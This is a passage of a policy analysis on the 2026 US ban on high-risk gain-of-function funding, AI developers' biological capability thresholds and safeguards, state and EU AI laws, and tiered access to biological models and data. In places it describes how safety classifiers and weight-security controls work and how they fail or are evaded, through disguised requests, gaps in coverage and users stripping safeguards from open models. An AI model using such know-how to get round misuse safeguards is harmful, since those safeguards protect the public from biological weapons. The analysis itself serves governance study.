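Once an agency funds a reviewed project, the university committee checks it at least once a year. If the work appears to meet the prohibited definition, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. These requirements address part of an earlier criticism in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, where Gillum (2025) called the executive order and proposed new laws "top-down, rigid, and reactive", in part because they focused on the point when scientists apply for funding.

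A university that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and up to five years of federal life-science funding. Baer (2026) warns in a law-firm analysis, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, that an incorrect certification could also expose the university to the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money from people who obtain it dishonestly. Even an honest failure to recognise and report an unexpected prohibited result can lead to the loss of funding.

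Each year, the review body may audit up to 25% of the projects that researchers have declared safe. If it chose them at random, a wrongly declared project would have at most a one-in-four chance of being audited. But a university gains little by declaring a doubtful project safe and could lose a great deal if the declaration is wrong. Universities will probably refer too many projects for review, which would make the 90-day target hard to meet, and some scientists will choose other subjects.

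The review body is less independent than its description suggests. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it, and it makes a recommendation to the agency that wants to fund the project. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it is further from the researchers than a panel inside HHS. But it is not the separate agency with legal powers that Richard Ebright asked Congress for in 2022.

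The ban also covers only federal money. A university with federal grants must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy only "strongly encourages" it to develop plans for stopping such work. A company with no federal funding has no binding duty, though ignoring the policy might count against it if it later applied for federal funding. The policy states that a complete ban would need new legislation. The law firm Jones Day (2026) wrote in its 17 November newsletter that an interagency group would explore further rules for private research.

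### A list of countries

The policy's limits on foreign research use a different test, based on where the research is done and who does it. Federal agencies may not fund any life-science research in a "country of concern", or research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. The ban applies regardless of subject, so even a study of wheat yields in a country of concern is ineligible for funding.

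The government replaced a list of pathogens with a list of places and people. Officials had 120 days to publish the new list and must update it at least once a year. This approach has a security rationale, because US inspectors cannot easily check what a laboratory in a hostile country does with the money. But a laboratory's location is a poor guide to what its experiments could do, and a blanket rule also prevents harmless cooperation.

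For other countries, the test depends more on an institution's capability than on its location. If the research could reasonably threaten health or security, the agency must assess the threat and find out whether the foreign institution can provide oversight that meets US standards. An institution with good safeguards can therefore still receive money if it is outside the countries of concern.

### Work that stays on a computer

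The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Otherwise, the policy applies only when somebody proposes to make or modify an agent based on the results. For example, a university could use federal money to train a model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity, but it would need to consider the ban if it planned to put those mutations into a virus.

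This follows from defining the rule by experimental outcomes, since a model by itself does not make a pathogen more transmissible. Defining it this way also spares much harmless work. The weakness is that one person may train a model and another may use it. Once the university has published its model, someone with no federal grant could use it, and the policy would not apply to them.

OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding. The policy does not specify what the group should look for or what should happen if it finds it. The National Academies had proposed if-then triggers for this purpose a year earlier, and the group would be well placed to use them.

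### Revising the ban

The policy provides for revision better than its title suggests. OSTP, which has authority to act on its findings, must review the policy at least every four years, taking account of new technology and problems in carrying the policy out. Each year the funding agencies report on the projects that went to review and recommend changes to the process, and the review body publishes its own report.

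OSTP will be reviewing its own policy, however, with no stated question to answer and no separate body to assess the evidence. The information will also be one-sided, because annual reports can cover the projects that went ahead but not what scientists would have learned from experiments they never did. A fair review would need other evidence of that loss, for instance from asking vaccine developers which questions they could no longer answer.

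The ban is to be reviewed every four years, with the first review due by July 2030, more than a year after the next president takes office. It is stricter than the earlier rules but no more permanent, because it is executive policy and not a statute. The next administration could withdraw it before the first review, as the present one did with the 2024 policy.

The policy does less for outside participation. It encourages but does not require universities to put local residents on their committees. The national review body must cover fields from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement, but it has no seats for the public. Intelligence agencies must have a chance to contribute. The policy does not require public comment before OSTP changes the rules. However, it divides authority by giving the university, the review body and the agency each a veto over a potential project.

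### Supporters and critics

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement by its director, Jay Bhattacharya, presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. In a newspaper article that Wain-Hobson quotes, Bhattacharya compares the care the policy requires with that of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in this account started the first nuclear chain reaction only after calculating that it had zero probability of blowing up Chicago. The policy is less strict than this comparison suggests, because it bans only work with a substantial risk. Virologists also lack the well-understood physics that let Fermi calculate the risk, so they have to estimate it.

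Wain-Hobson is most pleased that the policy gives the first responsibility to the lead researcher, who knows the experiment better than any government official. He thinks the required analysis will give scientists time to reflect, and he expects universities to cooperate because their funding depends on it. He also wants European governments to follow. His argument about expertise is good, but the later checks matter because the researcher also has the most to lose if the project does not go ahead.

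*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) quotes infectious-disease and biosafety specialists who share the American Society for Microbiology's worry about preparedness. Writing for FASEB, a federation of US biology societies, Galen Cobb (2026) described the change more neutrally, as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. Even critics of the ban could welcome that shift, since Gillum and the NSABB had both recommended definitions based on outcomes.

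Universities have mostly responded to the policy by preparing for it. UCLA (2026) posted an explanation for its researchers, and the biosafety association ABSA circulated a summary from COGR. The annual training the policy requires may prove to be one of its more useful parts. A former FBI agent who replied to Gillum in Issues in Science and Technology recalled that the earliest warning signs had come from scientists who noticed something odd, never from lists or fixed rules. But a scientist who could lose a grant over an honest mistake may hesitate to speak up.

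### The other NIH reform

NIH has been rewriting its general laboratory safety rules much more openly. The current guidelines, which date from 1976, cover only work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and similar molecules, so a university could study a dangerous natural virus without being subject to them. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on "biohazards". The policy would cover research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, or toxins and prions. It would also apply to privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money.

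The draft would require federal oversight for the riskiest research, send a middle group to the institution's committee, and make the investigator responsible for the rest. NIH promises less red tape for low-risk research. The draft is much closer to Gillum's tiered alternative than the July policy is, and it contains no comparable ban.

NIH held six regional listening sessions before writing the draft and, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, considered more than 200 comments. It then invited further comments until 19 October, including on whether the new scope would leave gaps. Outsiders could therefore try to influence the definition, although the number of comments does not show how many led to changes.

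The draft could also improve the evidence on near misses. NIH (2026) proposes that institutions report every incident at the two highest containment levels, as well as possible laboratory-acquired infections and any release that might endanger the community. A standard template would make the reports easier to compare. If NIH published the totals, officials could begin to see whether laboratories were becoming safer, which is hard to do under the July policy.

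NIH does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Under the draft, the policy would take effect six months after publication, so the current guidelines will probably apply until at least mid-2027.

### Waiting for the guidance

The July policy gave agencies until 17 November 2026, 120 days after its date, to explain how they would apply it. Another passage allows 180 days, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline. No agency appears to have published its guidance by early December.

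The delay prolongs the 2025 pause, which stays in place until the guidance and the review body both exist. Until then, scientists whose projects NIH flagged in 2025 cannot use the new review, even if it would clear them. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and name a responsible official. If the guidance comes after that date, the committees will have to start work without knowing how large a risk counts as "substantial".

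## Capability thresholds at AI companies and in AI law

The July 2026 policy mostly does not regulate computational work, so the companies that build chatbots largely decide how much help their products may give someone with dangerous biology. Since 2023 these companies have published rules for themselves, and lawmakers in Europe and some US states have begun to require them to follow such rules.

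### From a description to a safeguard

A company that uses a capability threshold describes a dangerous ability in words and tests its models for it. Someone at the company then judges whether a model has the ability. If it does, the company applies safeguards it chose in advance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took this approach in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

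Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 defines it as the point at which a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is "High" capability, the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

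For CB-1, Anthropic applies a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Some of them limit what users can get from a model, using separate AI programs called classifiers to monitor requests and answers and block those that seem to help with a weapon. Anthropic explained in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it was trying to prevent long chains of help, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

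The other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second (both figures are invented), a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, which might give security staff time to notice.

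### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. The policy then in force required the safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below". Anthropic had made that determination for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not for Opus 4. It reserved the right to remove the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the safeguards were ready in time because the company had started preparing them before it had a model that seemed to require them.

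Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. The company conceded in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could help a novice to that degree, and called the decision precautionary. It later used almost the same words about its GPT-5 reasoning model. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the classification as an example for other developers.

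The blog post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that ChatGPT Agent scored about the same as earlier OpenAI models on tests of dangerous capabilities. More importantly, according to the post, OpenAI argued for the first time that a product was safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous capabilities.

An outsider can check the second kind of argument by testing the model. To check the first, the outsider must also know whether the safeguards work and whether the company has switched them on everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one case where they were not on everywhere. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025, when it introduced ASL-3, until April 2026. Leaving out contractors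 is less serious than leaving out the public, but for most of a year nobody outside the company could have known about the gap.

### Who has to prove what

In both 2025 decisions, the company put the burden of proof on the claim that its model was safe. Suppose a company's experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. If the company requires safeguards only when it is 95% confident that the model is dangerous, it can release the model without them. If it requires safeguards unless it is 95% confident that the model is not dangerous, it has to add them before release. For any estimate between 5% and 95%, the two rules lead to different decisions on the same evidence.

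Many recent models fall in that range. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests the company can run quickly, but those results are not enough to establish how dangerous the models are. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Assuming the worst is reasonable when missing a capability could do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard.

But if every leading model crosses the threshold by default, the threshold no longer distinguishes more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. The finding that a model has crossed it also persuades few people outside the company. Anthropic had hoped to use such evidence to convince other companies and governments to act, but it reported that its own uncertainty made the case weak.

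Safeguards also burden scientists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked questions about how venom lowers blood pressure could obstruct such research, but a skilled attacker could disguise a dangerous task as the same research. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it admitted that it had prioritized catching dangerous requests over sparing harmless ones, so that it could launch sooner.

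### The Mythos 5 judgement

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, while Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", but found it much harder to decide whether the model was CB-2.

The strongest sign that the model had reached CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless goal. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

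Generalist teams took the top two places, which Anthropic thought suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But no team did the exercise without the model, so the specialists may have had little advantage on this task to begin with. Luck could also explain the result. With so few teams, a random ranking would put generalists in the top two places one time in five.

Other evidence also supported CB-2. The model was better than any earlier Claude model at predicting which altered versions of a viral shell would still assemble, a question that matters in gene therapy. Several experts who tried to get dangerous help from it said that it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

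However, the model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced a new one. It sometimes carried out plans despite having identified flaws in them, and it seldom challenged users' assumptions. Nobody had made any of its designs in a laboratory, so nobody knew whether they would work. Anthropic also gave less weight to high test scores because, in its experience, AI systems do worse in real work than on well-defined tests.

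The company concluded that Mythos 5 was near the border of CB-2 but had not crossed it. But it thought the model could probably speed up expert teams developing new weapons and materially raise their chances of success. It rated the remaining catastrophic risk as low but higher than for any previous model, and thought a determined, well-resourced state might have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected version.

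Anthropic assumed that the model had CB-1 capabilities unless evidence showed otherwise, but it did not assume the same about CB-2. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, a model near the threshold would have counted as over it because it was not sufficiently far below.

The practical difference was smaller than this suggests. Anthropic had planned mainly to extend ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request if a model crossed the CB-2 threshold, and it did something very similar with Fable 5. New classifiers pass frontier biology requests to an older, weaker model, and vetted biologists can apply for fuller access.

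Anthropic again concluded that its models met CB-1 but not CB-2 when it assessed Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, though it reached the September conclusion "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with other organisations, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. It noted that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, three models earlier.

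### A threshold reworded two weeks before

Two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 judgement, Anthropic changed the definition of the threshold for new weapons.

| | February 2026 wording | May 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
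| How bad the result could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The earlier wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and the later wording is given in full in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic said it changed the definition because the new one would "better track the threat model of concern".

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new definition considers only whether a model could replace scarce experts and ignores other ways it might help. The objection matters for Mythos 5 because Anthropic believed that the unprotected model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to what the February wording described. But the February version also required a much worse catastrophe, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed that threshold.

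The company chose the wording of the new definition shortly before being judged against it, when it probably already had a good idea of the test results. A government would normally avoid this by fixing the definition before testing began, or by letting somebody else change it. There may still be a good argument for the new definition, since replacing a person is easier to picture than giving "significant" help.

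### Dropping the pledge to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its 2023 policy to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general commitment.

In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any developer whose model could help create new biological weapons should be able to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing or misusing the model, but it does not promise to meet that standard if other developers don't.

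Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the ambiguity of the tests had weakened its public case that the risks were real. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, particularly at the US federal level. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at later levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

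The company also said it dropped the detailed lists of safeguards it had planned for future levels because it had found them too rigid. The new policy instead sets out the argument a developer should be able to make for the safety of its models. This approach is more adaptable, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether a company has made a strong argument than whether it has installed a particular control.

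Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises to publish safety goals, grade its own progress towards them, and report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and another employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a report is adequate. Outside review is required only when both the report covers a model that could greatly accelerate research and the public version omits important information.

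Even voluntary review can expose weaknesses in a company's risk assessment. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates research, and did not think it "adequately supports its conclusion" that the risk was very low. That part did not cover biology, but biologists with similar access might find similar weaknesses in assessments of biological risk.

### Whether the rule bent when it began to bind

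News coverage of version 3.0 focused on the lost pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises meant anything. Critics had made similar complaints before. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* appeared in 2025, after the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

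A company that promises to pause gives up nothing until the pause is due. Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels where it expected to have trouble complying, so nobody will learn whether it would have kept the promise. This supports the critics, although Anthropic could reply that announcing the change early was more honest than breaking the promise later.

The record on ASL-3 is better. In May 2025 the rule required Anthropic to act, and the company complied at what it called a reasonable cost. But eight days before applying the security standard, Anthropic had narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal the model. The company said that misuse by many people was more likely to come from users getting around the classifiers than from theft. That is plausible, but a rule does little to restrain a company that changes it so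 soon before applying it.

By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Not all the changes loosened it. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also keeps a public log of every change, which critics can use to identify the ones they oppose.

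Anthropic's policy is adaptive, with regular reports and clear authority to revise the rules, but it lacks the separation between assessors and rule-makers that McCray and colleagues found in all five of their programmes. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the risk reports and also propose changes to the policy, though the board must approve those changes after consulting the trust.

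### The argument from competition

Anthropic defends version 3.0 mainly by arguing that the world's safety depends on what all developers do. It says that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

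The argument can be right. Suppose a careful company receives 40% of all dangerous requests and blocks 90% of them, while its rivals receive the rest and block half. Then 34% of dangerous requests succeed. If the careful company withdraws its model and everyone making those requests moves to the rivals, 50% succeed.

But the example assumes that the rivals' models are just as capable. If only the careful company's model could help with these requests, 4% of them would succeed while the model was available and none would after the company withdrew it. A company at the front of the field therefore cannot rely on the argument as easily as one in the middle. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had achieved the best scores yet on a wide range of tests, including some in the life sciences.

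Anthropic partly accepts this in Version 3.0 of its policy. If it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its leading competitors have strong safety measures. However, the policy defines "highly capable" by whether a model could greatly accelerate research, and for now Anthropic tests this only for AI research. A model that was the best in the world at designing biological weapons but did not meet that standard would not trigger either promise.

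In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Because a company can consider a pause and decide against it, this gives outsiders little more to hold Anthropic to.

Every developer can make this argument at the same time, each citing the others as its reason for not stopping. The usual remedy is a rule that binds all of them. Anthropic agrees, and its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their models and whether the justifications are good enough. If competition prevents a company from keeping a safety promise, governments have a reason to write that promise into law.

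### What the laws count

GovAI considers the company frameworks a foundation for the EU AI Act's rules and for the laws in California and New York. But the laws use capability thresholds differently than the companies do. They generally determine which developers have duties by computing power or revenue, and one of those duties is to have capability thresholds.

| Instrument | What brings a developer under it | Who judges whether a model is dangerous | Who can change the trigger |
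|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "High-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | The developer, subject to the European Commission | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The developer | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California | The developer, under a state office's supervision | The state legislature |
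| White House accord | Signing it | The company, with an outside auditor | The signatories |

The EU AI Act (2024) comes closest to a capability rule. A developer whose general-purpose model exceeds 10²⁵ training operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm). The Commission can accept or reject the argument, designate a model below the limit if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it, and change the limit without a new law. The 2023 US executive order had roughly the same design, but the Act is legislation, which a new Commission president could not simply revoke.

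Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code requires every signatory to assess the risk of chemical and biological weapons, among others. Signatories must define risk levels in terms of capabilities and explain which levels they will accept, much as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. But the Commission's AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

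California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk partly by capability, since it covers expert-level help in making a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

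A California developer must therefore follow its own framework, but it chooses what the framework says and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Replacing a pledge to pause with something weaker, as Anthropic did, would probably be lawful under SB 53 if the company explained the change.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but it requires developers to report serious incidents sooner, generally within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

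All these triggers would miss even the more worrying of the two university vaccine models in the earlier example, which was trained with 10,000 times less compute than the European threshold and 100,000 times less than the American ones. The revenue test would exempt the university from the heavier duties regardless of compute. These laws target large general-purpose models and mostly don't cover specialised biological ones.

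### Opposition and the voluntary accord

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this criticism when he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. The inconsistency is less serious than it looks, because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and a mistake about whom it covers does less harm than it would have under SB 1047, but his objection about small models still applies.

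Companies have objected more to the number of different rules. Meta refused to sign the European code, complaining of legal uncertainty and of requirements that went beyond the AI Act. In the United States, opponents of state laws argue that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in competing with China. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

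The objection about duplication is reasonable, and New York's amendments partly addressed it by copying California's definitions. But duplication is a better argument for a federal law than for no law. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October, he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence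 Force".

Anthropic's documents show a company that defines a threshold, tests for it and rules on the result, with nobody to correct it. An external auditor could help, but one who only checked whether the company followed its own procedures would have approved the rewording of the CB-2 threshold, which went through the proper channels. The auditor would also need the authority to ask whether the threshold was a good one. The accord does not solve the competition problem, because a company that falls behind its rivals can stop complying without a legal penalty.

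Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect, California's technology department must recommend whether the legislature should change the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers.

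## Biological models, data and DNA synthesis

Most specialised biological models fall below the computing thresholds in the AI laws, and the July 2026 research policy mostly applies only once somebody proposes to make or modify an agent. To get that far using a model, a team needs data to train it, the trained model to produce a design, a supplier or a machine to turn the design into DNA, and a laboratory to use the DNA. Reformers have proposed capability-based controls at each of these steps, but controls on models and data conflict with a strong tradition of open science.

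### What Evo 2 left out

Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. Bloomfield and colleagues report that this made the model perform poorly on tasks about viruses that infect people, and that the protein model ESM3 also did worse on virus tasks because its developers had left out viral proteins. After Evo 2's developers published it openly, however, users weakened the safeguard.

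Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering the data is not enough by itself. It may still be worth doing, because a casual user may lack the skill to undo it. But developers cannot recall an open model, so their safeguard has to withstand everyone who ever downloads it, including people with better methods than existed at release.

Open release also has advantages. A university with little money can run and adapt the model, and outsiders can check the developers' safety claims, which is how the weakness in Evo 2's safeguard became known. Open release is also common. Chan and colleagues cite a detailed assessment of 57 leading biological tools, which found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component and that 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. The assessment found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it.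 A weak correlation could have gone unnoticed with so few tools, but developers were evidently not reserving open release for the safest ones.

### Review before training

Another option is to have reviewers weigh the risks and benefits of a biological model before anyone trains it, as Hanke and colleagues suggest in a proposal that Greenbaum summarises.

The vaccine laboratory in the earlier example shows why early review might help. Its second model could predict which mutations let a virus escape immunity. A reviewer who saw the plan beforehand could ask whether the team needed that ability for every strain or only for the one in its vaccine, and whether it meant to publish the weights. The team could easily change the plan at that stage. A year later, it would have spent its budget and might have promised the model to a journal.

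Reviewers cannot test a model before it is trained, so they would have to guess its abilities from its size, purpose and training data. The National Academies explain that biological models learn patterns from large datasets because scientists don't know the underlying rules of much of the biology, and this lack of knowledge also makes it hard to predict what a model will learn. A review before training would therefore clear some models that later turn out to be dangerous. It could catch obvious problems early but could not replace tests before release.

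Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports a warning that developers often release new biological models "without conducting basic safety assessments" that would be standard elsewhere in the life sciences.

### Managed access

Managed access gives developers an option between publishing a model and withholding it. Each user's level of access to a model, dataset or service depends on who they are and how risky the resource is.

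Greenbaum describes a framework by Feldman and colleagues that borrows from the "know your customer" checks banks use against money laundering. The provider applies three tiers of protection by verifying the user's institution, screening the model's outputs, and watching for suspicious patterns of use. For example, someone with a genuine university post would pass the institutional check but might still attract attention by repeatedly requesting designs unrelated to their stated project. Companies could adopt these measures without waiting for a new law.

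*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a framework by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello that NTI published in January 2026, starts from the tool instead of the user. One of its two principles is that access should depend on how risky the tool is. The two approaches work well together. For example, the vaccine laboratory could publish its first model for everyone and offer the second only to verified institutions, with monitoring.

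Managed access generally requires the developer to keep the model on computers it controls. The developer must then pay for servers, check applicants and answer complaints for as long as people use the model, which a company can afford more easily than a university group with a three-year grant. Managed access also fails if another group openly releases a model with the same abilities. A developer that bears these costs alone may therefore gain little safety, which is a reason for funders to pay for shared services and for governments to set a common minimum standard.

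### Five levels for data

Controls on data would apply earlier still. After the 2025 Asilomar summit, more than 100 researchers endorsed an entreaty on AI and biological weapons. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argued for the same cause. A companion paper, which proposes a Pathogen Data Board, describes the controls in detail, with five Biosecurity Data Levels.

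A dataset's level depends on what a model could reasonably be expected to learn from it. That depends mainly on the trait the data describe and the family of viruses they come from.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who gets access | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the things below | Everyone | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users under managed access | Logs of use, limits on how much a user can download |
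| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities | Physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose | Work inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural ones | Users who pass screening beforehand | The same, with facial recognition and records of the data's origin |

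The plain genome of a human cold virus would be at level 1, and measurements of how its mutations affect immunity would probably be at level 3. The level names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated, so level 4 data need not come from a biosafety level 4 laboratory.

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would use the data without taking it away. They would send their code to a "trusted research environment", which would run it on the data and release only results that had passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study patient records this way. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also stop researchers from removing the weights of any model they trained.

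Much of this technology is unproven for this use. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that hidden marks are hard to preserve when people edit the data or use it in a laboratory, and that software for spotting unusual behaviour lacks a good baseline of normal behaviour. Existing research environments have handled large health studies but not large AI training runs. A government could introduce levels 1 and 2 fairly soon, but levels 3 and 4 would need new facilities.

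### Appeals and revisions

The plan's guaranteed deadlines and right of appeal are based on experience at NIH, whose committees decide who may use certain human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months, that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. The plan would guarantee quick answers to access requests and questions about classification.

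They also want a neutral body to enforce the rules, because research funders and universities may be too lenient with their own projects. The rules would cover private companies as well. If Congress were slow to act, NIH could write a first version of the rules for the scientists it funds, as it did with recombinant DNA.

The plan sets no interval for the board's revisions, but it does identify a question they should answer, namely which kinds of data give a model dangerous abilities. Researchers could investigate this by training similar models with and without a particular dataset and comparing them. This is a better basis for revision than most biosecurity rules have, because researchers can look for the answer without waiting for a disaster. But the comparison would produce a more capable model, so they would have to do it in a secure environment and could not publish everything.

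### What open science would lose

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that open data speeds up discovery and helps scientists reproduce one another's work. If a team claims that its model predicts how a virus will evolve, other scientists normally check the claim by running the model on the same data. Under the proposal, they might have to apply for access to the data and wait.

Some secure environments already publish a log of every analysis, so an approved outsider could rerun the same code on the same records and see whether the result held. But the outsider could not freely combine the data with other sources or take the model elsewhere to study why it failed. Checking a known claim would be slower but still possible, while open-ended exploration would suffer more.

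Access would also be unequal. A large American university has lawyers, security staff and a recognised name, while a small laboratory in a poor country may have none of these, even if its scientists collected the virus samples. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a secure platform that small laboratories could use, with user fees supporting its running costs. This would help with computing costs, but it would not stop a committee from trusting famous institutions more than unfamiliar ones. Publishing the approval rate for each kind of applicant would at least reveal such a bias.

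Exempting data on serious outbreaks would help the scientists who need it most urgently. But at the start of an outbreak, officials may not yet agree that it is serious, and a laboratory that has to wait for their decision could lose the days when sharing would help most. An automatic exemption, triggered for instance by a health agency's alert, would be safer than one that needs a committee meeting.

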